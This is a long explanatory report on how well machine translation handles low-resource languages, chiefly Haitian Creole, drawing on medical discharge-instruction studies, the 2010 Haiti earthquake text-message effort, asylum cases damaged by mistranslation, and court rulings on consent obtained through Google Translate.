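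Machine translation for Swahili, Hausa and Amharic is improving quickly but still lags. Amharic has moved furthest from its place in older classifications, which listed it among the languages with very little data. When a sequence of translations includes Amharic, the best model now usually produces a usable final translation, though many passages still fail.

Machine translation for Quechua and Guarani still lags behind, even though both languages have millions of speakers and official status in at least one country. For well over a thousand smaller languages, Omnilingual MT offers some usable signal but not dependable translation, and more than 5,000 others are outside even its coverage.

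It is harder to tell how well models translate Haitian Creole. It is better covered than most low-resource languages, and its French vocabulary should help models read it. But the round-trip benchmark and the TranslateGemma tests did not include it, and the regional comparison by Azime and colleagues gives only an average for the Americas and Oceania. That average was 52.6 in the easier direction, between the averages for Africa and Europe, but it combines languages with very different levels of support. None of these studies tested a commercial model released since the middle of 2026, so the newest systems may translate Haitian Creole better than any published score suggests.

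## Hospital instructions and other medical translation

Recent general tests of translation have mostly left out Haitian Creole, but medical researchers have tested it at least twice. In 2024, raters found many potentially harmful errors in Haitian Creole and few in Spanish. In March 2026, newer models scored almost the same in both languages. The newer models may well be better, but the second test involved no human readers and used a different kind of text.

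### Twenty discharge instructions in 2024

In *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (*Pediatrics*, 2024), Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues compared translations of 20 discharge sheets by ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and professional translators. Raters scored each version for adequacy, fluency, connotation and severity, which is the risk of clinical harm. A severity score of 3 or lower, on a scale where 5 is best, counted as a potentially clinically significant error.

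The error rates for Haitian Creole fit a total of 60 ratings, which three raters would produce if each rated all 20 instructions. The rates can't be shares of the instructions themselves, because 8.3 percent of 20 isn't a whole number. Assuming three raters, the 20 bad ratings for ChatGPT-4 could come from as few as 7 instructions, if the raters mostly agreed, or from all 20, if each rater objected to different ones.

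| Source of Haitian Creole translation | Error rate | Ratings out of 60 | Instructions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 33.3% | 20 | 7 to 20 |
| Google Translate | 23.3% | 14 | 5 to 14 |
| Professionals | 8.3% | 5 | 2 to 5 |

The raters in this study were probably doctors, although Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) reports that patients gave the preferences. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) says that this study and an earlier one relied on bilingual physicians or volunteer native speakers. The earlier study used the volunteers, which suggests that this one used the physicians.

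Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 both did significantly worse than the professional translators in Haitian Creole. The difference between the two programs could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that Google Translate was safer. Raters preferred the professional version 48.3 percent of the time in Haitian Creole and 43.3 percent in Portuguese, but only 15 percent in Spanish. Brewster told Healio that the team had looked at only "one narrow dimension" of performance and that it was too early to endorse clinical use.

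### Newer models on vaccine and cancer leaflets

In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, a Stanford team (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 English documents into eight languages. Half the documents were official vaccine information sheets, and half were American Cancer Society leaflets. Each model then translated its own output back into English, and the team used LaBSE to compare the result with the original. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954.

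The study counts a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and as high-resource if it makes up more than 1 percent. The low-resource languages were Haitian Creole and Tagalog, and the high-resource ones were Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese.

| Measure | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip through the same model (LaBSE) | 0.948 | 0.952 |
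| Round trip with a different model translating back (LaBSE) | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| Agreement between the four models' translations (LaBSE) | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| Closeness to professional translations (COMET) | 0.879 | 0.837 |

The low-resource languages scored slightly better on both round trips and worse on the other two measures. The four models agreed with one another least in Haitian Creole (0.934), although Chinese was only slightly higher (0.939). The lower COMET score could mean that the translations were worse, that they were good but worded differently from the professional ones, or that COMET is less reliable in these languages.

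The professional translations give a reason to doubt the round-trip scores. When the models translated them back into English, LaBSE scores were between 0.92 and 0.94, below the average of 0.950 for the models' own translations. This is more likely because professionals rephrase more freely, which makes their translations harder to reverse, than because they preserved less meaning. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked last of the four models on the round trip, but it narrowly led on BLEU and COMET when the team compared the models' translations directly with the professional ones.

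All 22 documents are public and have published professional translations, so the models may have seen both versions in training. The team checked for this by shuffling the sentences in each document and repeating the test. The scores didn't change significantly in 83 percent of the combinations of model and language. This makes it less likely that the models had memorized whole documents, but a model that had memorized individual sentences would do just as well in any order.

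Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference between two languages does not show that they are equal. They also warn that automatic scores can miss an invented dose or an instruction that changes from "do not take" to "take". They conclude that their data can't justify relaxing human review of important medical documents.

### Why the two tests are hard to compare

The systems improved between the two tests, but almost everything else changed too.

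| | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Standard discharge instructions for children | Public leaflets about vaccines and cancer |
| Systems | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate | Four newer language models |
| Who judged | People, probably bilingual physicians | Software |
| What the result measures | Share of ratings that found a potentially harmful error | Average similarity to the original English |

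An average similarity of 0.955 can't be used to calculate the share of documents with dangerous errors. Suppose a leaflet has 40 sentences and a model reverses the meaning of one. The other 39 keep the score high, even if the reversed sentence explains when to call an ambulance. The 2024 raters would have marked the whole translation down for that sentence.

The type of text matters as well. In the 2026 test, cancer leaflets averaged 0.984 on the round trip and vaccine sheets 0.919, a much larger difference than the one between Spanish and Haitian Creole. Editors had polished both kinds of document for the public. The test included nothing like a doctor's hurried discharge note, which may have abbreviations, missing words and drug names.

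*OpenWHO* (2025) provides more evidence that language models have improved health translation. It used professionally translated World Health Organization courses that are shielded from web crawlers, so models are less likely to have trained on them. On its low-resource languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.79 chrF points higher than the largest model from *No Language Left Behind*. This too is an automatic score, and it doesn't measure how many of the remaining errors are dangerous.

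### Real instructions from a Seattle hospital

Martos and colleagues came closer to ordinary hospital conditions. They took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families in 2023 and 2024, and divided them into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and a Microsoft system each translated the sections into Spanish, Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali. Other professional translators then scored both versions without knowing which was which.

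The team counted a severity score of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. In one example from its scoring guide, the translation tells parents to check the position of the "test tube" instead of the feeding tube before each feeding. In another, it tells a patient to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the English said "changes in sensation".

| Language | Sections with such errors, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
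|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The rate of serious errors depends heavily on whether it is measured by section or by complete instruction sheet. In Spanish, 7 percent of the machine-translated sections had a serious error, but nearly a quarter of the complete sheets did, because a sheet counts as having an error if any of its sections has one. Families take home the whole sheet, so the second figure is closer to their actual risk. The professional translators also made many errors, so hospitals can't treat their work as a perfect standard.

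Somali had the worst results by far, as one would expect for a low-resource language. But Chinese also did badly despite having an enormous amount of text, so a lack of data can't be the only cause. Martos and colleagues suggest that large differences in grammar from English also make translation harder. Different people scored each language, so comparing machine and professional translations within a language is more reliable than comparing results between languages.

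The hospital also had less power to improve the system for Somali. It could adapt the software for other languages by supplying its own translated patient leaflets, of which it had 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, but Microsoft had not enabled this option for Somali. In a trial of two instructions per language, the extra text helped only in Vietnamese, so Somali speakers may not have lost much in this case.

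These results apply to an older type of neural translation system. The hospital chose it over a large language model partly because staff feared that a language model would invent text. A newer model might do much better in Somali.

### Results from other languages and hospitals

Other studies have found roughly the same order of languages, though the error rates they report vary widely. In 2021, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* reported that Google Translate kept the overall meaning of 94 percent of the Spanish statements its volunteers judged and 55 percent of the Armenian ones. One Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in a statement about what patients could take for pain.

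Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian, even though Russian is one of the most common languages on the web. The researchers put the potential for clinical harm at 6 percent or less, far below the rate for Chinese in Seattle. The difference suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on the type of instruction, the software and the definition of harm.

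*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools available in September 2024. Emergency physicians wrote four short instructions, and one professional translator per language scored the translations. The table gives the average for adequacy, fluency, meaning and severity, on a scale of 1 to 5.

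| Language | ChatGPT-4 | Microsoft Copilot | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 3.75 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3.94 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Vietnamese | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.69 |

The only significant difference was between ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate in Albanian. The translators found potentially harmful errors in three of the 12 Copilot translations, three of the 12 Google translations and none of the 12 ChatGPT-4 translations. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT-4 was safe, because even if the texts were a random sample, finding no harmful errors in 12 translations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. There were also no professional translations for comparison, so it is unclear how a human translator would have scored.

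The translators' comments are more useful than the averages. In an instruction about bleeding in pregnancy, Google translated "dates" into Albanian as "appointments". The tools often left abbreviations such as "CT" in English, which patients might not understand. But the translators also objected when a tool translated the name of a medicine, because patients need the English name to find it at an American pharmacy. A good medical translation therefore has to keep some English words and replace others.

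*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru et al., 2025) studied Amharic and Tigrinya and found that errors were most common in sentences with medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms or figurative language. The paper also tested ways of changing the text before translation, but these did not reduce clinical risk when the translation system was poor, so telling doctors to write more simply may not be enough.

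The most encouraging result for a small language is from Timor-Leste, a former Portuguese colony where Tetun is an official language. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate medical questions and answers into Tetun. They gave the model ten sample translations, then had it correct its own spelling using rules for adapting Portuguese words. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals rated 100 of the texts without knowing which ones a human had translated. Medical accuracy averaged 4.18 out of 5 for the model and 4.53 for a professional translator. Fluency averaged 3.86 and 4.33.

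The model was worse on both measures, but the gap in accuracy was much smaller than the one for Somali in Seattle. It isn't clear how much of the smaller gap comes from the newer model and how much from the careful instructions or the easier texts, which were study flashcards and general patient information. De Jesus and Nunes reported average ratings, not the share of texts with a dangerous error.

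Spanish still has the strongest support. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (January 2026), Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues reported that physicians and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 instructions accurate.

### What happens when a translator corrects the output

Hospitals can also have a professional translator correct the machine's output, which is called post-editing. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested this with 20 instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had written for individual patients. They compared GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with post-editing, and translation by a professional from the start. Forty-two translators, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing how each had been made.

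GPT-4o alone did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its overall quality averaged 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations and 3.9 for the post-edited ones. In Spanish and Bengali, GPT-4o alone was about as good as the professional translations. Across the six languages, the overall quality of post-edited text was similar to that of professional translations or better, and raters preferred the post-edited text 46.5 percent of the time and the professional translations 28.4 percent.

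Post-editing was also faster in every language except Armenian, where the difference was too small to be significant.

| Language | Minutes for post-editing | Minutes for professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Average | 7.1 | 16.8 |

The Somali figure is worrying because GPT-4o's Somali was among its worst output, yet the Somali editors spent less than half as long on corrections as the Spanish editors did. The finished Somali text also scored below professional translation for adequacy and fluency, although its ratings for meaning and risk of harm were similar. The editors may have accepted sentences they should have rewritten. All the translators worked for one company, so the difference in editing time could also come from individual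 working habits.

Saving ten minutes through post-editing may not get the sheet to the family much sooner. The times exclude administration and waiting, and Martos and colleagues note that a hospital usually waits several days for a professional translation. Post-editing would speed up discharge only if a translator were available at short notice, which is least likely for small languages.

Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, reviewed this research and concluded that the evidence increasingly favors post-editing over both unchecked machine translation and fully manual translation. Briva-Iglesias also warned that care could become both more efficient and more unequal if the software works well only in the largest languages. Brewster and colleagues did not include Haitian Creole in the 2025 trial, so it is unknown whether Haitian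 Creole editors would save as much time as the Arabic editors or as little as the Armenian ones.

### Haitian Creole in Miami's clinics

Medical translation into Haitian Creole has difficulties that more training text would not necessarily solve. *Recommendations for Overcoming Linguistic Barriers in Healthcare* (Mompelat, 2025) describes them in Miami, which has a large Haitian population.

Haitians speak different varieties of Creole. People in Haiti who know only Creole mostly speak *kreyòl rèk*, while people who also know French tend to speak *kreyòl swa*, which is closer to French and has more prestige. Mompelat considers the two different enough to treat separately, but existing datasets don't label texts by variety. Pronunciation and grammar also vary by region. In northern Haiti, for example, some people say *kinan m* for "mine" instead of the standard *pa m*.

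This variation could affect tests of translation as well as the translations themselves. A bilingual doctor who rates a Creole instruction probably knows French medical vocabulary and may accept a French-sounding term that a patient wouldn't understand. The 2024 raters could therefore have missed some problems that a patient who speaks only Creole would have.

Patients in Miami also switch between Creole, French, English and Spanish. Someone might write *Mwen bezwen yon refill pou tansyon mwen* ("I need a refill for my blood pressure"), using the English word "refill". A system built only for Creole may misread or drop that word. This matters most when a clinic translates patients' messages into English, but the tests of Haitian Creole have covered only translation from English.

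Medical terms are another problem because Haitian Creole often has no single agreed word for a condition. Diabetes can be *dyabèt*, from French *diabète*, or *maladi sik*, literally "sugar disease". A bilingual nurse may prefer *dyabèt*, while a patient may find *maladi sik* clearer. If a translation switches between them, a reader could think they are two illnesses.

Linguists disagree about where new terms should come from. A project at MIT created Creole vocabulary for science teaching, and critics objected that it relied too heavily on French. Terms based on French are easy to match with what Haitian doctors learned in training, but most Haitians don't speak French and can find them hard to understand. A hospital could partly avoid the problem by using a short glossary that Haitian patients have checked, and by explaining each technical term the first time it occurs.

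Anyaegbuna and colleagues tried to measure where models get their medical vocabulary. On average, Haitian Creole translations kept 24.3 percent of the English medical terms on the team's list but only 1.0 percent of the French ones. The team took this as a sign that the models favor English-derived terms. But the English count included only exact spellings, and if the French count worked the same way, it would have missed most French loanwords. It would not have matched Creole *kansè* to French *cancer*, for instance, or *vaksen* to *vaccin*.

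Some bilingual medical text exists. Santé publique France's *Bilingual French/Haitian Creole Health Record* (2021) is a 210-page booklet for consultations with migrants. Mompelat also found communication cards for American clinics, but their vocabulary is simple and limited. Much of this material pairs single terms or general advice across the two languages, so it would give a system few examples of instructions for one patient. Mompelat proposes collecting more text with Haitian clinicians and community groups, and combining a language model with a searchable store of medical terms, but there are no test results yet.

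### A trial that would settle the question

To measure how much Haitian Creole translation has improved, researchers would need to compare old and new systems on the same texts. They could start by having current models translate the 20 instructions from 2024 and comparing the results with the original ChatGPT-4 and Google translations. The current models would also translate a larger set of real notes that have never been online. The trial should include professional translations, post-edited versions and a parallel test in Spanish.

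The raters should include professional translators, clinicians and Haitians who know little English or French, because each group may notice different errors. They should not be told where each translation came from. *HealMed* (2026), a study of medical question answering in nine languages, calls for criteria specific to medical translation, such as consistent terminology and wording that sounds natural in a clinic. For Haitian Creole, the raters would have to agree in advance on how to treat French-based terms.

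The trial would also have to be much larger than the one in 2024. Before it began, the researchers would set the largest extra error rate they could accept from a machine, here called *d*. If *p* is the true error rate of both machine and professional, the usual estimate of how many instructions each must translate is:

*n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of success. With an error rate of 8 percent and a limit of 5 percentage points, *n* is about 460. *n* could be lower if both translate the same instructions and tend to fail on the same ones, but 20 would still be far too few.

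Even a correct translation may not help a parent who finds it confusing. Briva-Iglesias notes that existing studies focus on the quality of the text and neglect whether patients understand it and act correctly. The 2021 study of Google Translate came close to testing this by asking volunteers to explain each instruction in their own words. But the volunteers all spoke English well, and on average they had lived in the United States for 23 years.

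A trial in Haitian Creole could ask parents who speak little English how much medicine they would give, how often, and what would make them return to the hospital. Those who don't read Creole easily could listen to a recording of the instructions. The first participants should be parents whose children are well, because it would be wrong to test unchecked translations on families who depend on them for a child's care.

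## Translation in disasters, asylum cases and policing

When an earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince on 12 January 2010, no publicly available software could translate Haitian Creole. Haiti's emergency services had stopped working, but 70 to 80 percent of the cell towers were soon running again, and most adults had a phone. Survivors could text for help in Haitian Creole, but few of the foreign rescuers could read it.

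### How volunteers translated the messages

Aid workers set up a free number, 4636, for these messages. Munro (2010), who coordinated the translation, describes how reports of trapped people went to search and rescue teams in Haiti. Within 48 hours the organizers had a website where volunteers could translate messages as they arrived. More than 1,000 people joined in the first few days, most of them Haitians living abroad. They translated each message, sorted it by type of need and marked its location on a map. Meier and Munro report in *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response* that this took ten minutes on average. The volunteers also shared an online chat, where someone often recognized a street or slang word that the others didn't know.

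*Crisis MT* (Lewis, Munro and Vogel, 2011) puts the total at about 80,000 messages and 2,000 volunteers. After a month, paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais gradually took over. First responders said the volunteers had helped save hundreds of lives, but this estimate doesn't separate the effect of translation from the effects of the phone line, the maps and the rescue teams. A report by the project, which came to be called Mission 4636, ranks translation as its largest and most important information-processing task and concludes that no new technology played a significant role.

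### A Creole system in under five days

On 19 January, a week after the earthquake, Microsoft's translation team received an email asking whether it could build a system for Haitian Creole. Nobody on the team knew the language, and they had no text in it. Lewis (2010) recounts in *Haitian Creole* that the team released a first version 4 days, 17 hours and 30 minutes later. The last stretch included about 20 hours of nonstop work, according to the announcement quoted in Microsoft's *Translator Fast-Tracks Haitian Creole*.

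The most useful text came from Carnegie Mellon University, which had collected Creole and English sentences for DIPLOMAT, a speech translation project abandoned in the 1990s. The university released the sentences shortly after the earthquake. The team added the Bible, government documents and, as they became available, text messages that the 4636 volunteers had translated. Within a couple of days, it found a Creole speaker with training in linguistics, who answered questions about grammar and spelling.

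The system was statistical, so it needed many examples of each word, but Creole writers shorten words in many ways. "Help me" is *ede mwen* in full, but people texting often wrote *edem*. The team expanded these short forms in both the training text and users' input. It also removed accents from Creole input because senders often left them out, but it couldn't remove them from translations into Creole, where readers expect them.

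A few months later the system had about 150,000 training segments. It scored 29.9 BLEU from Creole into English and 18.3 in the other direction. Only 36 of the 586 test sentences were text messages, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it handled emergencies.

The volunteers did not use Microsoft's system, or the one Google released several days later, to translate the 4636 messages. Some used a simpler dictionary program that one of them had written. Relief workers did use Microsoft's system for other purposes. Lewis and colleagues sorted 200 of the requests it received over the following months and judged about 5 percent related to the relief effort. They consider this a low estimate because they left out requests whose purpose was unclear.

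### The 2011 competition

*Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) describes a later competition in which other researchers translated 1,274 of the messages into English. Teams could train their systems on about 124,000 Creole entries with translations. Roughly a quarter of these were Bible verses, more than two-fifths were names or entries from glossaries and dictionaries, and only 14 percent were real text messages.

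Each team could translate the messages as sent or after Haitian Creole speakers had corrected the spelling and written out the short forms. In one message, they changed *poto-prins* to *Pòtoprens*. The best system scored 33 BLEU on the corrected messages and 29 on the originals, and most of the others also lost about 4 points. In an emergency nobody would have time to correct the messages first, so the lower score is more realistic.

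BLEU scores didn't always match human judgments. On the corrected messages, a system from Hyderabad scored 14 and one from Koç University in Istanbul scored 23. But judges rated the Hyderabad system at least as good as its rivals in 43 percent of comparisons, and the Koç system in 31 percent.

The competition also exposed errors by the human translators. One sender near Petit-Goâve asked for tents and medicine and objected to the way United Nations troops were handling people. The volunteer's translation kept the request but left out the complaint. It was good enough for someone delivering supplies, but anyone reading the English messages to learn how the relief effort was going would have missed the complaint.

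The organizers removed names and phone numbers from the messages but kept addresses so that researchers could work on mapping. Kreyòl-MT later left the collection out because of privacy concerns, which the addresses probably help explain.

### Why support came only after the disaster

Haitian Creole had millions of speakers before 2010, and Carnegie Mellon had held useful training text since the 1990s. Statistical translation was already the standard method, so a basic system was possible years earlier. The most likely reason none was available is that no company saw enough demand to pay for one. This is an inference, since neither Lewis's account nor the later paper documents such a decision.

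The disaster made the work easier because it led the university to release its data, brought in volunteers and produced thousands of new translated messages. Lewis and colleagues also call Creole an exceptional case, because its words change form very little and a surprising amount of text was found quickly. Five days would probably not be enough for a language with many word endings and no abandoned research project to draw on.

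Even so, the system arrived 12 days after the earthquake, when there was little hope of finding more survivors under the rubble. The same researchers urged their field to prepare for the next crisis with a "cookbook" of common emergency text, which volunteers would translate as soon as a disaster struck. Volunteers can reuse skills such as mapping from one disaster to the next, but translation often has to start again in a new language. Translating the cookbook in advance, at least into large languages in earthquake and hurricane zones, would save more time.

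Machine translation can also fail in an emergency when the language is well supported, as Spanish is. In a simulated earthquake in Colombia, software translated the names of neighborhoods such as Salitre as if they were ordinary Spanish words. This kind of error is more serious than clumsy grammar because it can give a rescue team the wrong address.

### How a small error can damage an asylum claim

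The *Kreyòl-MT* paper notes that large Haitian communities live in the Dominican Republic, Chile, Brazil and elsewhere, and that many immigrants report relying on machine translation every day. For people who fear deportation, a translation error can be dangerous. Haitians who were about to lose temporary protected status in the United States told Human Rights Watch (2026) that they expected criminal groups in Haiti to target them for kidnapping and extortion, because the groups would assume that anyone returning from America had money.

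American asylum rules give applicants reasons to turn to a translation app. In April 2024 the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organization, petitioned the government over a rule that required applicants to bring their own interpreters to asylum interviews. Everett (2023) writes in *The Language of Record* that an applicant who arrives without an interpreter may be held responsible for the delay and eventually denied permission to work. Everett adds that interpreters in immigration court translate only what the applicant says and what people say to the applicant. The applicant may therefore not understand what others say about the case.

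Officials check an asylum applicant's honesty partly by comparing the written statement with what the applicant says in interviews. If a translation changes who was present, when something happened or what someone was called, the two accounts no longer match, and officials may conclude that the applicant is lying.

Some of these errors are easy to make when translating from Haitian Creole. The pronoun *li* can mean "he", "she" or "it", and *nou* can mean "we" or plural "you". *Yo te menase nou* could therefore mean "they threatened us" or "they threatened you". A human translator can usually tell which is meant from the rest of the story, but software that translates one sentence at a time has to pick one without that context.

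Longer statements are more likely to contain a translation error. Suppose a statement has 100 sentences, and the software has a 1 percent chance of changing a person, date or name in each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

### Reported asylum cases

In the best-known example, from 2020, a U.S. court rejected the asylum claim of a woman who spoke Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages, because her written statement differed from her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through an event alone, but the statement referred to "we". Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) reports that Uma Mirkhail of Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators, later found that a translation program had changed "I" to "we".

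The article relies on Mirkhail's account and doesn't name the program or say who used it. Pashto has separate words for "I" and "we", so ambiguity in the language is an unlikely cause of the error. Poor software for Pashto is more plausible. But whoever submitted the statement apparently didn't have a Pashto speaker check it first, and the court treated a difference in one pronoun as a reason to disbelieve her.

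Others have repeated this case, including the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, in an article on AI and asylum seekers. These accounts all describe the same woman, so they are evidence of only one case.

Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) describes translations that gave wrong time frames and turned people's names into months. The Afghan calendar may explain some of the name errors, since Asad is both a common male name and the name of a summer month in Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages. A human translator would know which was meant and could also convert the date.

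Translation software has also made errors with Spanish. A woman seeking asylum described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but is also a colloquial way to say "my father". The software translated this as "my boss", according to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*. The error made family violence look like abuse by an employer. Spanish has ample training text, so the likely causes were the informal expression and the lack of a human check.

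The only figure in these reports, 40 percent, is unreliable because it was not measured. A member of Respond's Afghan team told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40 percent of asylum decisions to be wrong if officials relied on machines. In Context, Respond's founder said a translator had estimated from memory that machine translation had caused problems in 40 percent of the Afghan cases he had worked on. These are probably two versions of the same remark.

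The founder also told Context that Haitian Creole speakers had faced significant problems, but the article gives no details.

### What immigration agencies use

Nobody outside the agencies knows how often American immigration officials use machine translation, though there is evidence that they do. Rest of World cites a 2019 ProPublica report that officers were instructed to use Google Translate when checking asylum applicants' social media accounts. Futurism's *Language Barrier*, summarizing a 2023 Guardian investigation, says officials were instructed to use free programs such as Google Translate to communicate with people they detained. Several large translation companies with immigration contracts also advertise machine translation, but this doesn't show that the agencies bought or used it in asylum cases.

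Haitians also had trouble with CBP One, an app that people at the Mexican border generally had to use to book an appointment before seeking asylum. It was available in only three languages, with limited Russian and Portuguese features, according to the ACLU of Florida. Haitian Creole was one of the three, but the Haitian team at Respond Crisis Translation called the Creole version full of errors and virtually unintelligible.

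Futurism mentions a page of common questions whose Creole version appeared as a string of letters. It wrongly describes CBP One as a translation app, and it is unclear whether a machine translated the Creole text. A fault in the software that displayed the page could also have produced the string of letters. Either way, a Creole speaker who looked at the page before its release would have noticed the problem.

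Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a more systematic test of newer models. In 2025, eight linguists made 655 evaluations of how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered the sort of questions refugees ask. The answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish were less accurate and less useful than those in English, with the largest gaps in Kurdish and Pashto. One Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which represents the government the person had fled.

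The linguists noted differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, compared with 159 for an automated judge based on Gemini. The linguists were often unsure, but the judge's assessments never indicated uncertainty. Respond has an interest in the result because it provides human translation and campaigns against the unsupervised use of machines. The test also covered answers to questions rather than translations of asylum statements, and it did not include Haitian Creole.

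### An arrest over a morning greeting

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photo seemed to fit the translation. The police discovered the mistake while questioning him and released him, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017).

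Police confirmed that they had mistakenly arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and had released him. Most of the other details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, including the claim that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The police would neither confirm nor deny that account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

Explanations for the software's failure are guesses. Readers who knew Arabic discussed it in the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). The caption was a single word, *yisabbihhum*, apparently short for a colloquial blessing meaning "may God give them a good morning". One reader pointed out that changing one letter gives "slaughter them", and another that dropping a letter gives a word that can mean "hurt them". A third found an old dictionary meaning, "to attack in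 the morning". A fourth suspected that the greeting was rare in the formal Arabic on which such systems were mostly trained.

Arabic as a whole has plenty of text, but its spoken varieties have much less, so machine translation can still work poorly for speakers of a large language. However, the police were the ones who decided to make the arrest. Arabic is widely spoken in Israel and the West Bank, and if the Haaretz account is right, the police could have avoided the mistake by showing the post to one Arabic speaker.

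### Searches agreed to through an app

American courts have examined machine translation most closely in cases about car and luggage searches. Police who lack a warrant or another legal ground can still search someone's property if the owner consents, but the government must then prove that the owner consented knowingly and voluntarily.

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered a traffic stop in which a state trooper typed questions into Google Translate and the driver, who spoke little English, read the Spanish on a laptop. The trooper said he had asked "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google Translate rendered the first as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* usually means "to look for", so the driver could have thought the trooper was asking to find the car. The driver answered "yeah, yeah, go", and the trooper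 found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

The judge excluded the drugs from evidence. The driver had failed to understand questions nine times during the stop, and nobody had kept a record of what the trooper typed, so it was impossible to know what the driver had agreed to. The government argued that the trooper had relied on Google in good faith. The judge replied that an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or destination, but not to get consent for a search that would otherwise be illegal.

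Part of the evidence was a round-trip translation, in which Google translated the Spanish question back into English as "Can I find the car". This is weak evidence by itself, but two professional interpreters also testified that the Spanish was not a natural way to ask for a search.

Other courts have reached different results with similar Spanish. The table covers five cases involving an app and one without.

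| Case | How the officer asked | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2017 | In English, then with *puedo buscar* from Google Translate | Yes |
| Kansas, 2018 | Google Translate | No |
| Nebraska, 2020 appeal | Phone app, then a word of Spanish and gestures | Yes |
| Pennsylvania, 2021 | Google Translate | Yes, though the judge criticized the app |
| Kentucky, 2025 appeal | Google Translate | Yes |
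| Ohio, 2025 appeal | In English, after refusing an interpreter | No |

In the Texas case, which the Kansas judge discussed, the driver opened the trunk after the officer asked in English and pointed, which suggested that he understood. In the Nebraska case, *United States v. Garcia-Garcia* (2020), the dispute was over *bolsa*, the app's word for "bag", because the traveler argued that he had agreed to a search of his backpack, not his suitcase. A Spanish-language expert agreed that people don't usually call luggage a *bolsa*, but said the word could mean a suitcase in the right context. The officer had already used it while pointing to the traveler's baggage ticket, and the traveler had answered all five questions from the app sensibly. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the search, with one judge dissenting.

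That court asked whether a reasonable officer would have believed that the traveler understood and agreed. Under this test, a search can be legal even if the translation was wrong. The test also explains why the quality of the Spanish doesn't predict the outcome. In the Pennsylvania case, the app used *registrar*, which means "to search" in this sense and is a better choice than *buscar*. But Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* reports that the government presented no evidence of the word's meaning, so the judge wasn't convinced that the translation was accurate. According to Above the Law, the app had also turned the officer's question into a statement, which the judge found more coercive. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that the judge wrote that the app had "an alarming capacity for miscommunication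 and error" but still allowed the evidence.

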